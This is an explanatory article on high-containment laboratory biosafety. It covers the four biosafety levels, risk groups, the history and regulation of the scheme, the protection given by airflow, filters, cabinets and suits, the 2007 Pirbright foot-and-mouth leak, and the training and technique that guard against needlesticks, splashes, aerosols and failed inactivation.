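# Buildings and Behaviour in High-Containment Biosafety Rules

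## What the four biosafety levels require

Biosafety levels are four graded sets of precautions for laboratories that handle microbes. They run from BSL-1, for strains that do not normally make healthy adults ill, to BSL-4, for agents such as Ebola virus. Each level combines rules about working practices, protective equipment and the building. Critics argue that the rules for the top two levels, known as high containment, give too much weight to the building and too little to training and conduct, partly because an inspector can check a fan more easily than good technique. Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues (2026), in *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, come close to this view when they name human error, inadequate training and differing procedures as the primary causes of biosafety failures. However, they also complain that existing standards cover the structure of laboratories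 incompletely, so they do not want less attention to buildings.

In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) set out the levels in a joint manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (BMBL). Other countries use close equivalents, sometimes under other names, such as Canada's "Containment Levels".

### The three components and the four steps

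Work practices are what people do: technique, procedures, supervision, emergency response and reporting. Safety equipment encloses either the hazard or the person. The main example is the biological safety cabinet, a ventilated enclosure in which a worker can open a culture without breathing what comes off it. Facility specifications cover the room and its fixed systems, such as doors, ducts and drains. Biosafety specialists call safety equipment the primary barrier and the facility the secondary barrier, according to their distance from the microbe. The cabinet protects the person working at it, and if something escapes, the room protects everyone else.

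The levels are cumulative, so a BSL-3 laboratory must meet the BSL-1 and BSL-2 requirements as well as its own. The table shows what each level adds. It is based on *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021), a guide to the current edition from ABSA International, the biosafety profession's association, with some facility details from the trade magazine Lab Manager. An aerosol is a mist of particles fine enough to hang in the air, and an autoclave is a steam steriliser.

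| Level | Microbes | Work practices added | Safety equipment added | Facility specifications added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Well-understood agents that do not consistently cause disease in healthy adults | Handwashing, care with sharps, no eating or drinking, decontamination of surfaces and waste | Gloves and lab coat | Sink, adequate lighting |
| BSL-2 | Agents of human disease that pose a moderate hazard | Limited access, occupational health programme | Cabinet for any procedure that may produce a splash or aerosol | Autoclave and eyewash within reach, self-closing doors |
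| BSL-3 | Agents that may cause serious or lethal disease when inhaled | Controlled access, double containers for live material that leaves the room | Cabinet for all procedures with infectious material, solid-front gowns, respirators where needed | Two self-closing doors in series, separation from corridors, ducted inward airflow |
| BSL-4 | Exotic agents that spread by aerosol, often kill and have no vaccine or treatment, and related agents of unknown risk | Change of clothes on entry, shower on exit, daily checks of containment and life support, decontamination of all waste before it leaves | Sealed cabinet, or air-supplied suit | Airlocks with airtight doors, sealed inner shell, dedicated ventilation, pass-through autoclave |

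BSL-1 consists mostly of rules of conduct, and a competent teaching laboratory would meet its requirements. CDC's *Laboratory Biosafety Level Criteria*, the relevant chapter of the 1999 edition, lists ten practices for BSL-1 and six modest requirements for the room. The practices include a ban on mouth pipetting, which means drawing liquid up a tube by sucking on it. The room needs a sink, washable surfaces and fly screens on any window that opens, and it cannot have carpets.

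At BSL-2 the same chapter lists four differences from the level below: staff are trained in handling pathogens and supervised by competent scientists, the director limits access during work, everyone takes extreme care with contaminated sharps, and certain procedures are done in a cabinet. The first three concern conduct or supervision, and the fourth still depends on workers recognising which procedures create aerosols, such as centrifuging, grinding, blending, shaking vigorously, or opening a container whose pressure differs from the room's. The building hardly changes from the level below. In 1999 CDC set no specific ventilation requirements at BSL-2, though it advised planners of new laboratories to consider an inward flow of air.

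Containment begins to depend heavily on the building at BSL-3, because the microbes there can infect people through the lungs and a closed door does not stop air. Fans draw air from the corridor into the laboratory and ducts carry it away, so air tends to leak inward. The requirements for staff are also stricter. Under the 1999 criteria, the laboratory director had to ensure that all personnel "demonstrate proficiency" in standard technique and in the operations of that particular facility before they worked with a BSL-3 organism.

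In that edition, CDC recognised that some existing laboratories lacked the full set of BSL-3 building features, such as the double-door entry and the sealed holes around pipes and cables. It allowed them to do routine BSL-3 procedures, such as growing a microbe to identify it, in a BSL-2 facility if exhaust air went outdoors, air flowed into the room, access was restricted during work, and staff rigorously followed the BSL-3 requirements for practices and safety equipment. Only the laboratory director could make this decision. The provision bears directly on the critics' complaint because CDC waived some building requirements for routine diagnostic work but none of the required practices. It kept the airflow requirements, which suggests that it considered some building features more important than others.

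Later editions have superseded the 1999 text, but a similar arrangement survives informally. According to Lab Manager, laboratories use the label "BSL-2+" for work that typically combines BSL-3 practices with a BSL-2 facility. BMBL contains no such level, and institutions may define it differently.

### Suit laboratories and cabinet laboratories

BSL-4, or maximum containment, comes in two designs. Boston University's *Biosafety Levels* distinguishes a cabinet laboratory, where staff handle every agent inside a Class III cabinet, from a suit laboratory, where they wear protective suits. A Class III cabinet is a gas-tight box that workers reach into through heavy gloves sealed to its wall, so they never share air with the microbe. In a suit laboratory, staff work at more open Class I or Class II cabinets and wear one-piece suits supplied with clean air through a hose. The pressure is higher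 inside the suit than in the room, so air flows out through a small tear rather than in.

In a cabinet laboratory the tightest barrier surrounds the microbe, while in a suit laboratory it surrounds the person. Both are sealed rooms with their own air supply and exhaust, and often their own building. Training requirements also rise at this level. Boston University's rules call for specific and thorough training in extremely hazardous agents, and staff must also understand what each practice, device and design feature contributes to containment.

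### Risk groups are a different scale

Microbes have a four-step scale of their own, and people often confuse it with the biosafety levels. A risk group describes the harm an agent can do. Garbuglia and colleagues give the definitions that NIH, CDC and the World Health Organization (WHO) accept:

- Risk Group 1 agents do not cause disease in healthy adults.
- Risk Group 2 agents cause disease that is rarely serious and often treatable or preventable.
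- Risk Group 3 agents cause serious or lethal disease, for which prevention or treatment may exist. The risk is high for the individual and low for the community.
- Risk Group 4 agents are likely to cause serious or lethal disease, usually without any available prevention or treatment, and the risk is high for both.

A biosafety level describes the laboratory and the work done in it. The level should depend on both the agent's risk group and the work planned with the agent.

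An agent's risk group does not always match the biosafety level at which laboratories handle it. NIH lists HIV in Risk Group 3 because untreated infection is lethal, yet laboratories use BSL-2 for routine diagnostic work on clinical specimens, according to Lab Manager. HIV does not ordinarily spread through the air, and a tube of a patient's blood endangers a technician mainly through a needle or a splash. Gloves, careful handling of sharps and a cabinet for the messier steps address those risks, and directional airflow would add little. Laboratories take stricter precautions when they culture or concentrate the virus because the hazard is different, even though the risk group is the same.

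The sixth edition's *Agent Summary Statements* recommend containment for particular pathogens, but CDC and NIH similarly caution that these recommendations "should serve only as the starting point" for a laboratory's own assessment. Risk Group 4 agents, the highest category, are the exception. According to Lab Manager, NIH requires BSL-4 for all work with them.

### Where the scheme came from

The equipment came first, from weapons research. In 1943 Hubert Kaempf, a soldier at Camp Detrick, the US Army's biological warfare site in Maryland, built the first prototype of what became the Class III cabinet. Arnold Wedum, who directed industrial health and safety at Detrick from 1944 to 1969, did more than anyone to turn such devices into a system. According to Garbuglia and colleagues, his 1953 paper *Bacteriological Safety* defined classes of cabinet and described other containment equipment,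 such as sealed sleeves for centrifuges. It also stressed gloves and masks for work with airborne pathogens.

By then there was evidence that people were catching infections in ordinary laboratories as well. In 1949 Sulkin and Pike sent questionnaires to about 5,000 of these laboratories and identified 1,342 laboratory-acquired infections, 39 of them fatal.

The idea of grading followed in the 1960s. In 1965 Allen and colleagues sorted pathogens into hazard classes A to H and laboratories into three containment classes. They held the principal investigator responsible for safety and called for staff training, accident procedures and regular inspections, which suggests that conduct mattered from early on. Four years later Wedum proposed four levels of risk for pathogens, which developed into today's risk groups.

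According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, an overview of the regulations, biochemists performed many of the early experiments with recombinant DNA (the splicing of genes from one organism into another), and they had less experience than microbiologists in managing biological risks. After a voluntary moratorium, participants at the 1975 Asilomar conference agreed that containment should be part of the design of an experiment and that its effectiveness should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. They recommended physical barriers and biological ones, such as a host strain too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They also recommended good microbiological practice, which was especially important for the less experienced biochemists.

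NIH turned these principles into guidelines in 1976, and by 1979 CDC and NIH had a framework with four levels, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. WHO published the first edition of its own laboratory biosafety manual in 1983, which set detailed requirements for BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories. *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (BMBL) came out in 1984, partly in response to the surveys of infected laboratory workers that Sulkin and Pike had begun. The introduction to its fifth edition traces its principles, containment and risk assessment, back to the first edition. It defines containment by "microbiological practices, safety equipment, and facility safeguards", listing practices first. Practice was therefore part of the framework from the start, even if it has since lost ground at the upper levels.

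### Advice, law and funding conditions

CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* is advisory. Its editors write in the foreword that they do not intend it as a regulatory document, though they recognise that some people use it as one. Hatcher and McCormick-Ell (2026), who head the CDC and NIH offices behind the manual, were blunter in *Dear Colleague Letter*. They wrote because a laboratory might turn away a service dog by citing the manual's line barring animals unrelated to the work, but they told laboratories more generally that BMBL "lacks the authority to mandate changes" to an institution's practices or policies.

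CDC and NIH's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2009) acknowledged that legislation and regulation had in some circumstances made these precautions mandatory. Since 1976 NIH has also required institutions, as a condition of funding, to run a biosafety committee for recombinant DNA work, with at least five members, two of them from outside the institution. The committee's decision on containment is final for that work. Most of these committees also oversee other dangerous research, although NIH does not require them to.

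Federal rules also cover "select agents", a list of pathogens and toxins that could pose a severe threat. Anyone who holds one must register, put staff through security checks, keep an inventory and report incidents, whatever the biosafety level of the room. A laboratory with no federal research money and no listed agent could therefore build to BSL-3 without being subject to either the funding conditions or the select-agent rules, though ordinary workplace-safety law would still apply.

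Some governments legislate more directly. An EU directive defines the levels for member states, and China's State Council issued regulations in 2004 on supervision, pathogen handling and legal liability for laboratories that do not comply. The American arrangement may change. NIH announced a Biosafety Modernization Initiative in autumn 2025. According to its summary of one consultation (2026), it planned six regional listening sessions to inform a new biosafety policy.

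### How the current edition weighs practice

The sixth edition, published in 2020, is still the one CDC posts. In its foreword, the editors call "protocol-driven risk assessment" the "core principle", meaning that a laboratory should start from the procedure it plans to carry out, rather than from the building or the worker, and choose precautions to fit.

The detailed revisions mostly concern conduct. At BSL-3, ABSA International lists new detail on reporting exposures, respiratory protection programmes, moving samples to lower containment and verifying that decontamination has worked. It lists only one change for the building, a clarification of the annual tests of the facility's performance. WHO's manual of the same year also lists good practice and staff competence ahead of facility design among its core requirements.

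But the sixth edition also puts more stress on the hierarchy of controls, a ranking from general occupational safety. It ranks removing a hazard above enclosing it, and enclosing it above relying on procedures and training, because a physical control keeps working when somebody is tired or in a hurry. On that reasoning, a facility specification deserves more trust than a rule about technique, however much the rule matters. A set of US defence regulations, *32 C.F.R. Subpart H*, required engineering controls to be "the primary means of personnel and environmental protection". The same rules required those controls to be certified and shown to keep working, so even there the equipment depended on people to test and maintain it.

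## What airflow, filters, cabinets and suits protect against

Cabinets and suits protect the worker, while the room's airflow, exhaust filters and waste treatment mostly protect people outside the laboratory. Either kind of protection can therefore fail while the other works, as when staff are infected in an excellent building or drains leak from a laboratory that protects its staff well.

### Directional airflow

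Fans keep a BSL-3 or BSL-4 laboratory at slightly lower pressure than the corridor by extracting more air than they supply. The difference is usually some tens of pascals, less than a thousandth of atmospheric pressure, but it is enough to make air flow into the laboratory through gaps. A difference of 15 pascals drives air through the crack under a door at up to about 5 metres a second, too fast for a drifting aerosol to move against.

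Most of this effect disappears when somebody opens the door. If the fans extract a tenth of a cubic metre of air per second more than they supply, air moves inwards through an open doorway of two square metres at only 5 centimetres a second, and a person walking through drags air along much faster. BSL-3 laboratories therefore have two doors in series, so that one can stay shut while the other is open.

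Staff monitor the pressure on a gauge and check the direction of flow by releasing a little smoke at the door. A harder test is to stop the exhaust fan and see whether air starts to flow outwards, because a supply fan that keeps running will pressurise the room. Clogged filters and badly balanced fans can cause the same reversal more gradually. According to *Microbial Aerosols Generated from Standard Microbiological Laboratory Procedures*, designers may also seal rooms at the highest containment level so that they hold an agent in if the exhaust filter system malfunctions.

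Ventilation also dilutes whatever workers release into the room, but it does so slowly. Engineers measure it in air changes per hour, the number of times the fans supply the room's whole volume. If fresh air mixes perfectly with the air already there, the concentration of an aerosol falls exponentially:

C(t) = C₀ × e^(−nt)

Here C₀ is the starting concentration, n is the number of air changes per hour and t is the time in hours. Clearing 99% of the aerosol takes ln(100)/n hours. At 12 air changes per hour, that is 4.6/12 of an hour, or about 23 minutes.

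The same equation gives the dose to a worker who spills something and stays in the room. In total, the worker inhales as much of the microbe as they would in five minutes at the starting concentration, and 63% of that dose comes in the first five minutes. Doubling the ventilation would halve the dose, while leaving after 30 seconds would cut it by about 90%. In a real room the dose would be higher than the equation predicts, because the air beside a fresh spill holds far more of the microbe than the room's average.

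People in the corridor or the street are much safer because, as long as air keeps moving inwards, an airborne microbe can reach them only through the exhaust duct.

### Exhaust filters

High-efficiency particulate air (HEPA) filters clean the air in that duct. A standard HEPA filter captures at least 99.97% of particles 0.3 micrometres across, which is close to the hardest size to catch. The filter is a mat of fibres that can catch particles smaller than the gaps between them, including particles the size of a single virus. Larger particles are too heavy to follow the air around the fibres, so they hit them, while the smallest ones move about at random and bump into a fibre on the way through.

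Some laboratories put two filters in series. If each lets through 0.03% of the particles, the pair should let through about nine in 100 million. This holds only if neither filter is torn and no air leaks around the frames, so technicians test mainly for tears and leaks. They release a harmless aerosol upstream of a filter and scan its downstream face and seals with a detector.

Many laboratories repeat this test every year, though little research supports that interval. *The Biosafety Research Road Map*, which identifies gaps in the evidence for biosafety practice, lists the best interval for recertifying cabinets and ventilation filters as an open question. It also calls for a standard way to measure how airtight a laboratory is, and warns against perpetuating biosafety "folklore".

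An exhaust filter protects the community but not the worker, who is upstream of it. It also does not stop microbes that leave in waste water, on clothing or inside an infected person.

### Safety cabinets

A cabinet protects the worker by capturing an aerosol close to its source, before it mixes with the room air. In a Class I cabinet, air flows in through the open front, past the work and out through a HEPA filter. This protects the worker but lets unfiltered room air flow over the culture. A Class II cabinet adds a downward stream of filtered air that keeps the culture clean, and its protection depends on a balance between the inward and downward flows. A Class III cabinet is sealed, with no open front, but its gloves and seals can still leak.

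Technicians certify a Class II cabinet by measuring its inward and downward airflow, checking the filters for leaks and watching how smoke moves at the opening. *Performance evaluation of biological safety cabinets*, a field study, also lists noise and lighting among the critical measurements. According to its introduction, protection depends on a cabinet's performance in use as well as its design.

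The potassium iodide method measures more directly how much escapes. A technician generates a fine mist of the salt inside the cabinet and counts the particles that reach samplers in front of it. The result is an operator protection factor. A factor of 100,000 means the worker's exposure is roughly a hundred-thousandth of what it would be at an open bench.

Parks, Hookway and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Air Inflow and Interfering Factors on the Performance*, used this method on a Class I cabinet, two Class II cabinets and a simpler ventilated station for staining tuberculosis-type bacteria. They varied the speed of the inward airflow, then added ordinary disturbances from fans, opening doors and people walking past. Without disturbances, the Class I cabinet protected well even at 0.3 metres a second, and the staining station did so at 0.38. With disturbances, both kept a protection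 factor above 100,000 at their specified airflow but performed worse at lower speeds. The two Class II cabinets differed significantly, and only one passed every test with disturbances. A sound cabinet can evidently tolerate some traffic at its specified airflow, but two cabinets of the same class may not protect equally well.

*Rethinking Mitigation Measures* (Boggs, Gaudioso and colleagues, 2014), a chapter on managing biological risk, describes how cabinets fail in use. It cites a 1978 finding that the amount of aerosol escaping from a cabinet rises in direct proportion to the speed of a cross-draught. Poorly trained workers also rest absorbent pads or tube racks on the front air intake, which disrupts the protective airflow. Because these workers still feel protected, they may not put on a respirator or choose another method.

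Certification can fail too. Boggs and colleagues describe a cabinet that certifiers passed four times over several years, even though nobody had removed the shipping cover from its filter and air blew out of the front at the worker. In 1993, an American standards body began accrediting certifiers in response to such failures.

In another of their cases, a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial infection, in February 2006 after cleaning a chamber used to expose animals to aerosols. The chamber was in a BSL-3 laboratory, but CDC found that it opened directly into the room with no primary barrier around it. Inward airflow could protect people in the corridor from aerosols released by the chamber, but not the worker in the room.

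### Positive-pressure suits

In a suit laboratory, workers share the room with whatever escapes from the cabinets, so they wear suits that keep out aerosols and splashes. A suit protects only its wearer. Its outer surface may carry microbes that could put the community at risk, so staff pass through a chemical shower before taking it off.

Staff test a suit by closing its valves, inflating it and checking whether it holds pressure. They also inspect the gloves, which are thinner than the rest of the suit and get the most use. A suit can fail if its air supply stops, a seam splits or a glove tears. Positive pressure makes a tear much less dangerous in a room full of aerosol, but it helps little against a needle, which carries the microbe through the hole it makes.

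### Waste and the drain at Pirbright

Everything that leaves a high-containment laboratory may be contaminated. Solid waste usually goes through an autoclave built into the wall, with one door on each side and a lock that prevents both from opening at once. Staff check the autoclave by placing temperature probes inside it. Liquid waste is harder to treat because there can be thousands of litres of it. Laboratories may use heat or chemicals.

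The difference between sterilisation and chemical disinfection was central to the Spratt (2007) inquiry, *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus*. Sterilisation aims to destroy every microbe, while chemical disinfection aims only to reduce the number to a very low level, so how many survive depends on how many there were at the start. For this reason, British laboratories handling the more dangerous human pathogens had to sterilise their liquid waste with heat. Laboratories handling foot-and-mouth virus, which is harmless to people but devastating to livestock, could still use chemicals.

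The only two UK facilities licensed for live foot-and-mouth virus shared a site at Pirbright in Surrey. The Institute for Animal Health (IAH), a publicly funded laboratory, did research and diagnosis, while a company called Merial made vaccine. Both worked at Category 4, the strictest British level for animal pathogens, on a scale separate from the biosafety levels. On 3 August 2007 tests confirmed the disease in cattle a few kilometres away, and it eventually reached eight premises. The strain dated from 1967 and was not thought to be circulating in nature. Defra, the government department responsible for farming, traced it to the site "beyond reasonable doubt" in *FOOT AND MOUTH, Surrey, UK* (2007).

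Investigators from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace-safety regulator, found no problem with the negative pressure or the air filtration in either facility. Spratt judged airborne escape very unlikely because it would have required an aerosol release inside, a breakdown in a double set of HEPA filters and a wind towards the farms, all together, and the wind blew that way on only four days in the relevant period. HSE did find a lapse in technique by one IAH group, which had been freeze-drying concentrated virus without filtering the air that came off it and may have released virus into the laboratory. Spratt did not blame the outbreak on this, since the room's negative pressure and filters would have contained any release.

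In July Merial grew two 6,000-litre batches of virus. Its site director estimated that perhaps 10% of the virus stayed in the cell debris left over from production, which Merial treated with citric acid and sent down the drain as liquid waste. Spratt calculated that even if the acid destroyed 99.99% of that virus, a billion infectious units would remain. The true figure could have been higher, because solid matter can interfere with disinfectants and nobody had validated the treatment on this kind of waste.

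The waste then ran through pipes shared with IAH to a plant that held it in caustic soda for 24 hours. Because the pipes might carry live virus, they officially counted as part of Category 4 containment. Most were clay, and IAH's engineers believed some were up to 50 years old. A survey for HSE found misaligned joints, tree roots, corrosion, groundwater leaking into the pipes and a manhole that could overflow, none of which would have caused major concern in an ordinary drain.

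Spratt thought it most likely that virus leaked into the soil and reached the surface during exceptionally heavy rain around 20 July, or that a manhole overflowed, and that vehicles then carried the virus away. Several 32-ton lorries had taken uncovered subsoil from the site along the lane that the farmer used to reach his cattle. But nobody had clear evidence of live virus in the waste or the soil, and Spratt could not say with confidence which facility the virus came from. He added that the pipes had probably leaked for months or years without causing an outbreak, so something unusual may have happened that July. HSE's *Foot and Mouth outbreak in Surrey* (2007) also reached only a probable conclusion.

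The fault in the drain was already known. IAH, Merial and Defra had corresponded about replacing the pipes since 2003, but they had not settled the cost, the specification or how much Merial was responsible for. *Foot and Mouth Disease 2007* (Anderson, 2008), a review of the whole outbreak, reports that Defra's regulator knew live virus was probably entering the drains and relied on the final treatment plant to deal with it. Defra accepted this as a "tacit risk" without formally raising it with anyone more senior. Defra's routine inspections did not test any part of the facilities. IAH managed the treatment plant, but its biosafety officer did not know that Merial expected live virus in the waste.

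HSE found that Merial had met its responsibility to pre-treat its waste, according to Farmers Weekly's *Foot and mouth disease outbreak reports published* (2007). Parliament's Select Committee on Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills concluded in its *Sixth Report* that the regulator's failings appeared to have contributed. A Defra official rejected this and told the committee that the site's management was responsible for biosecurity.

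The part that probably failed at Pirbright was a facility feature, which counts against any general claim that buildings get too much attention. But it failed because several organisations let it decay and did not tell each other what was in it, so behaviour mattered too. The age of the laboratories was a poor guide to the danger. IAH's were old and fell well short of the expected standard, but Spratt thought the more likely source was waste from Merial's state-of-the-art production plant.

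A second leak that November was a rough test of the repair. A faulty valve at Merial again released live virus into the shared drains. By then the government had made better drains a condition of Merial's new licence, and they held the virus even though communication between Merial and IAH had improved much less. IAH told Anderson that it had not known Merial was producing vaccine again.

Other releases have also involved waste. Garbuglia and colleagues describe a Belgian vaccine plant that released wild poliovirus into waste water in 2014. They also link expired disinfectant to a 2019 brucellosis outbreak around a veterinary institute in Lanzhou, China, which had 10,528 cases by November 2020. Better pipes or stronger fans would not obviously have made up for the expired disinfectant.

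### How strong the evidence is

Laboratories can measure what a filter or cabinet does to a test aerosol, but it is much harder to show how many infections the device prevents. In *Evidence-Based Biosafety*, Kimman, Smit and Klein (2008) reviewed the evidence for laboratory biosafety measures. They called the data on equipment and laboratories "scarce and fragmented", and concluded that nobody knew how much any specific measure contributed to overall safety.

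They used laboratory-acquired infections as indirect evidence. Most of these infections had no apparent direct cause, which suggested either that staff had missed a failure or that the containment was too weak even when working as designed. Missed failures call for better alarms and training, while weak containment calls for stronger barriers. When a record lists the cause only as unknown, readers cannot tell which problem occurred.

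Later work has filled only part of this gap. Parks and colleagues tested cabinets under realistic disturbances, but a protection factor is useful only alongside an estimate of the exposure it reduces. A factor of 100,000 makes an unprotected worker's exposure to 1,000 particles negligible, but reduces exposure to a billion particles only to 10,000. *Microbial Aerosols Generated from Standard Microbiological Laboratory Procedures* notes that workers' exposure during modern laboratory tasks is generally unknown, which makes it difficult to judge whether the containment matches the risk. Comparable field measurements are harder to find for suits.

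Some evidence on upkeep comes from *Assessment of biorisk management systems in high containment laboratories*, which gives checklist scores for 32 European laboratories (25 BSL-3 and seven BSL-4) in 2016 and 2017. Out of a maximum of 1.00, scores ranged from 0.87 to 1.00 for cabinets and from 0.58 to 1.00 for ventilation. The three lowest ventilation scores all belonged to BSL-3 laboratories. The scores do not measure leakage, but these laboratories evidently met the requirements for cabinets more consistently than those for ventilation.

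The physics of filters and airflow is well understood, and tests on cabinets show very large reductions in exposure. The evidence is weaker on how much a device that passes its test reduces infections or escapes. That makes it hard to say how much safer a second filter or a higher ventilation rate makes a laboratory.

### Why engineering ranks above procedure

The hierarchy of controls ranks eliminating a hazard first, followed by substituting something safer, engineering controls, administrative rules and working procedures, and finally personal protective equipment. Engineering controls rank above procedures because they depend less on people's constant attention.

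This argument is particularly strong in microbiology because people cannot see or smell the hazard. Workers can respond to a spill only after noticing it, and the unexplained infections that Kimman and colleagues discuss suggest that workers often notice nothing. A rule about technique also cannot cover a danger that nobody has recognised, and *A Review of Accidental Aerosol Generation in Laboratories and Laboratory-associated Infections* finds that the specific procedures that create infectious aerosols often remain unidentified. A cabinet captures an aerosol even if nobody expected it. People living near a laboratory have a further reason to prefer physical barriers, because they cannot supervise its staff.

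Boggs and colleagues accept the ranking but think the phrase "hierarchy of controls" leads many people to see engineering controls as the most important part of managing biological risk. Some laboratories then rely entirely on these controls and neglect procedures and protective equipment, which can lead to a false sense of safety and an overdesigned building that costs too much to run and maintain. Speakers at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Identifying Areas for Possible Action (Breakout Sessions)* similarly questioned whether adding engineering controls always increases safety.

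They object partly because the categories are hard to separate sharply. A cabinet is an engineering control, but the worker has to keep its intake clear and a competent technician has to certify it. A BSL-4 suit counts as personal protective equipment, the lowest rank, although it depends on an engineered air supply and is the worker's main protection from the room's air. Even a safer substitute has to be checked. In 2004, eight people at a research institute in Oakland, California, needed preventive antibiotics because the supposedly dead anthrax bacteria they were using were alive.

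Physical barriers do depend on people, as these examples show, but they depend on fewer decisions than procedures do, and somebody else can check many of those decisions. A fan needs competent maintenance at intervals, and a gauge or an alarm can show when it has failed, whereas careful technique takes attention at every step and a lapse may leave no trace. The advantage is lost when nobody checks, as with the covered filter and the Pirbright drain.

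The building does not protect against some routes of infection. A needle delivers a microbe directly into the body, so the room's pressure, exhaust filters and air changes make no difference to the dose. A worker can still prick a finger inside a cabinet. The hierarchy of controls suggests eliminating the needle where the experiment allows. Where the experiment requires a needle, protection depends mostly on how the worker handles it.

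## What training and laboratory technique protect against

Needlesticks are only one way people can be exposed to a microbe despite the building's safeguards. A worker can also splash a culture into an eye, breathe in aerosols from a carelessly opened tube, send out a supposedly inactivated sample that still contains live microbes, contaminate their skin while undressing, or take an infection home without telling anyone. Laboratories rely mainly on a particular practice to guard against each of these, and on training to make it routine.

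### Needles and animals

In *Biosafety*, Wilhelmsen and Hawley, two safety officers with long experience at Fort Detrick, warn that workers injecting an animal may inject themselves instead, and that the animal may bite or scratch them. As standard precautions, workers sedate or restrain the animal before bringing a needle near it. They drop the used needle straight into a hard-walled container and never recap it, because a needle that misses the cap can go into the other hand.

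At BSL-4, thick gloves and a bulky suit make all of this harder. In 2008 the directors of most North American BSL-4 laboratories agreed on a common approach to training. The group's paper, *Framework for Leadership and Training of Biosafety Level 4 Laboratory Workers* (Le Duc, Anderson and colleagues, 2008), identifies procedures with animals or sharp instruments as the greatest risk. It recommends that workers master these procedures at a lower biosafety level first. Most laboratories also require at least two people for handling animals, however experienced the workers are.

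Specialists disagree about whether two people should be present for every kind of BSL-4 work. Nisii, Castilletti and colleagues (2013), in *Biosafety Level-4 Laboratories in Europe*, report that American and European BSL-4 scientists strongly opposed requiring this, and complain that authorities do not always have documented evidence that a new rule works. A second person can help in an emergency but could also be exposed.

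### Splashes and contaminated hands

Working in a cabinet does not always protect against splashes. *A Review of Accidental Aerosol Generation in Laboratories and Laboratory-associated Infections* describes two researchers who caught Zika virus after pouring a culture into a funnel inside a cabinet, probably because some of it splashed out. Using a pipette instead of pouring reduces this risk, and a face shield protects the eyes and mouth if a splash still occurs. Small plastic tubes with snap-on caps are common in biology, but Wyneken, Cerles and colleagues (2023), in *Rate of Splashes When Opening Microfuge Tubes with Various Methods*, found limited evidence on how often opening one causes a splash.

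Workers can also carry a microbe to their own faces. Observers who watched 93 people at work in 21 BSL-2 laboratories counted 396 touches to the face, an average of 2.6 an hour per person. About a quarter of the workers never touched their faces, while one did so 16 times an hour. Roughly half the touches were to the nose, mouth or eyes, where a microbe can enter the body.

Workers who thought an infection would be serious touched their faces less often, but the effect was modest. This suggests that warning people about the danger would not change the habit much. A mask or face shield is probably more reliable because, like the hood of a BSL-4 suit, it blocks the hand even when the worker is not thinking about it.

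### Aerosols from ordinary procedures

The same review collected 125 infections that people had probably caught by inhaling a microbe in a laboratory. In 101 of them, the original reports did not identify a procedure. The procedures they did identify were often routine. Two researchers fell ill with a dangerous strain of *E. coli* after using a vortex mixer, which shakes a tube to blend its contents, on an open bench. Another researcher caught tick-borne encephalitis after doing every step of a procedure inside a cabinet except one, which used a centrifuge.

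The main precaution against aerosols is to work in a biosafety cabinet. If a machine does not fit inside one, workers can seal the samples in a closed container and open it in the cabinet afterwards. They also wait before opening a centrifuge so that any aerosol can settle.

The review summarises two experiments by Pottage and colleagues that measured how technique affects the number of live microbes in the air. In the first, scientists diluted samples and spread them on plates while instruments monitored the air. Novices produced an average of 14.7 colony-forming units (particles that can each grow into a visible colony) per cubic metre, and experienced scientists produced 9.9. The second experiment included deliberately poor technique, and flicking open a snap-cap tube produced the highest reading, 8,000 units per cubic metre.

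A person doing light work breathes about 20 litres of air a minute. By a rough calculation, they would inhale about 18 units an hour at the novices' level, 12 an hour at the experienced scientists' level, and 160 a minute at 8,000 units per cubic metre. Wilhelmsen and Hawley put the infectious dose of the bacterium that causes tularaemia at about 10 inhaled organisms. If a culture of that bacterium behaved like the test samples, even an experienced scientist could inhale an infectious dose within an hour at an open bench.

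The actual dose would depend on the culture's concentration and its distance from the worker's face. Still, the comparison suggests that avoiding a few bad habits matters more than years of experience, and that good technique cannot replace a cabinet when the infectious dose is so low.

### Samples that should be dead

Laboratories often need to analyse a dangerous microbe with equipment in a BSL-2 room, so staff first inactivate the sample with heat, chemicals or radiation. If the treatment fails, their colleagues handle a live pathogen with few precautions and without the protection of the high-containment building.

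In June 2014, a scientist in a BSL-3 laboratory at CDC in Atlanta treated anthrax bacteria with formic acid, put some of the material on a culture plate to check that nothing had survived, and saw no growth after 24 hours. Staff then moved the material to BSL-2 laboratories. The plate happened to stay in the incubator, and about a week later somebody noticed bacteria growing on it. Dozens of staff had potentially been exposed. None became ill, and CDC later judged it extremely unlikely that any of them had encountered live anthrax.

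Garbuglia and colleagues describe the incident as improper inactivation by personnel. CDC's own investigation placed more responsibility on management. It found that the overriding factor was the lack of a written experimental plan approved by senior scientists. It also found that nobody had approved the sterilisation method for this use, and that the laboratory could have used a harmless strain instead. More careful technique by the scientist would not have corrected any of these faults.

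Anthrax is particularly hard to inactivate because it forms spores, which resist disinfectants and harsh conditions. Checking for surviving spores is also difficult, because treated spores may take longer than usual to grow and a test of only part of a sample can miss them. If ten spores survive and a scientist puts a tenth of the sample on a plate, the chance that none lands on the plate is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A clean plate is therefore weak evidence that no spores survived, even after a long incubation.

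The best protection is an inactivation procedure that the laboratory has tested on the same microbe at the same concentration, followed by a check with enough material and enough time. Since 2017 the US select-agent rules have required laboratories to validate their inactivation procedures and certify the results. Without such a check, researchers may first learn of a failure from the experiment itself. In the 2004 anthrax case, the Oakland researchers discovered their mistake when 49 of 50 injected mice quickly died (Manheim and Lewis, 2022, *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*).

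### Taking off protective clothing

Protective clothing poses the greatest risk when workers take it off, because its outer surface may be contaminated and they are often tired. Staff remove it in a fixed order and avoid touching the outside with bare skin. In a BSL-4 suit laboratory, they first go through a chemical shower in their suits, which makes a later mistake less serious. A hospital laboratory testing a patient for Ebola usually has no such shower, so safety there depends more on technique.

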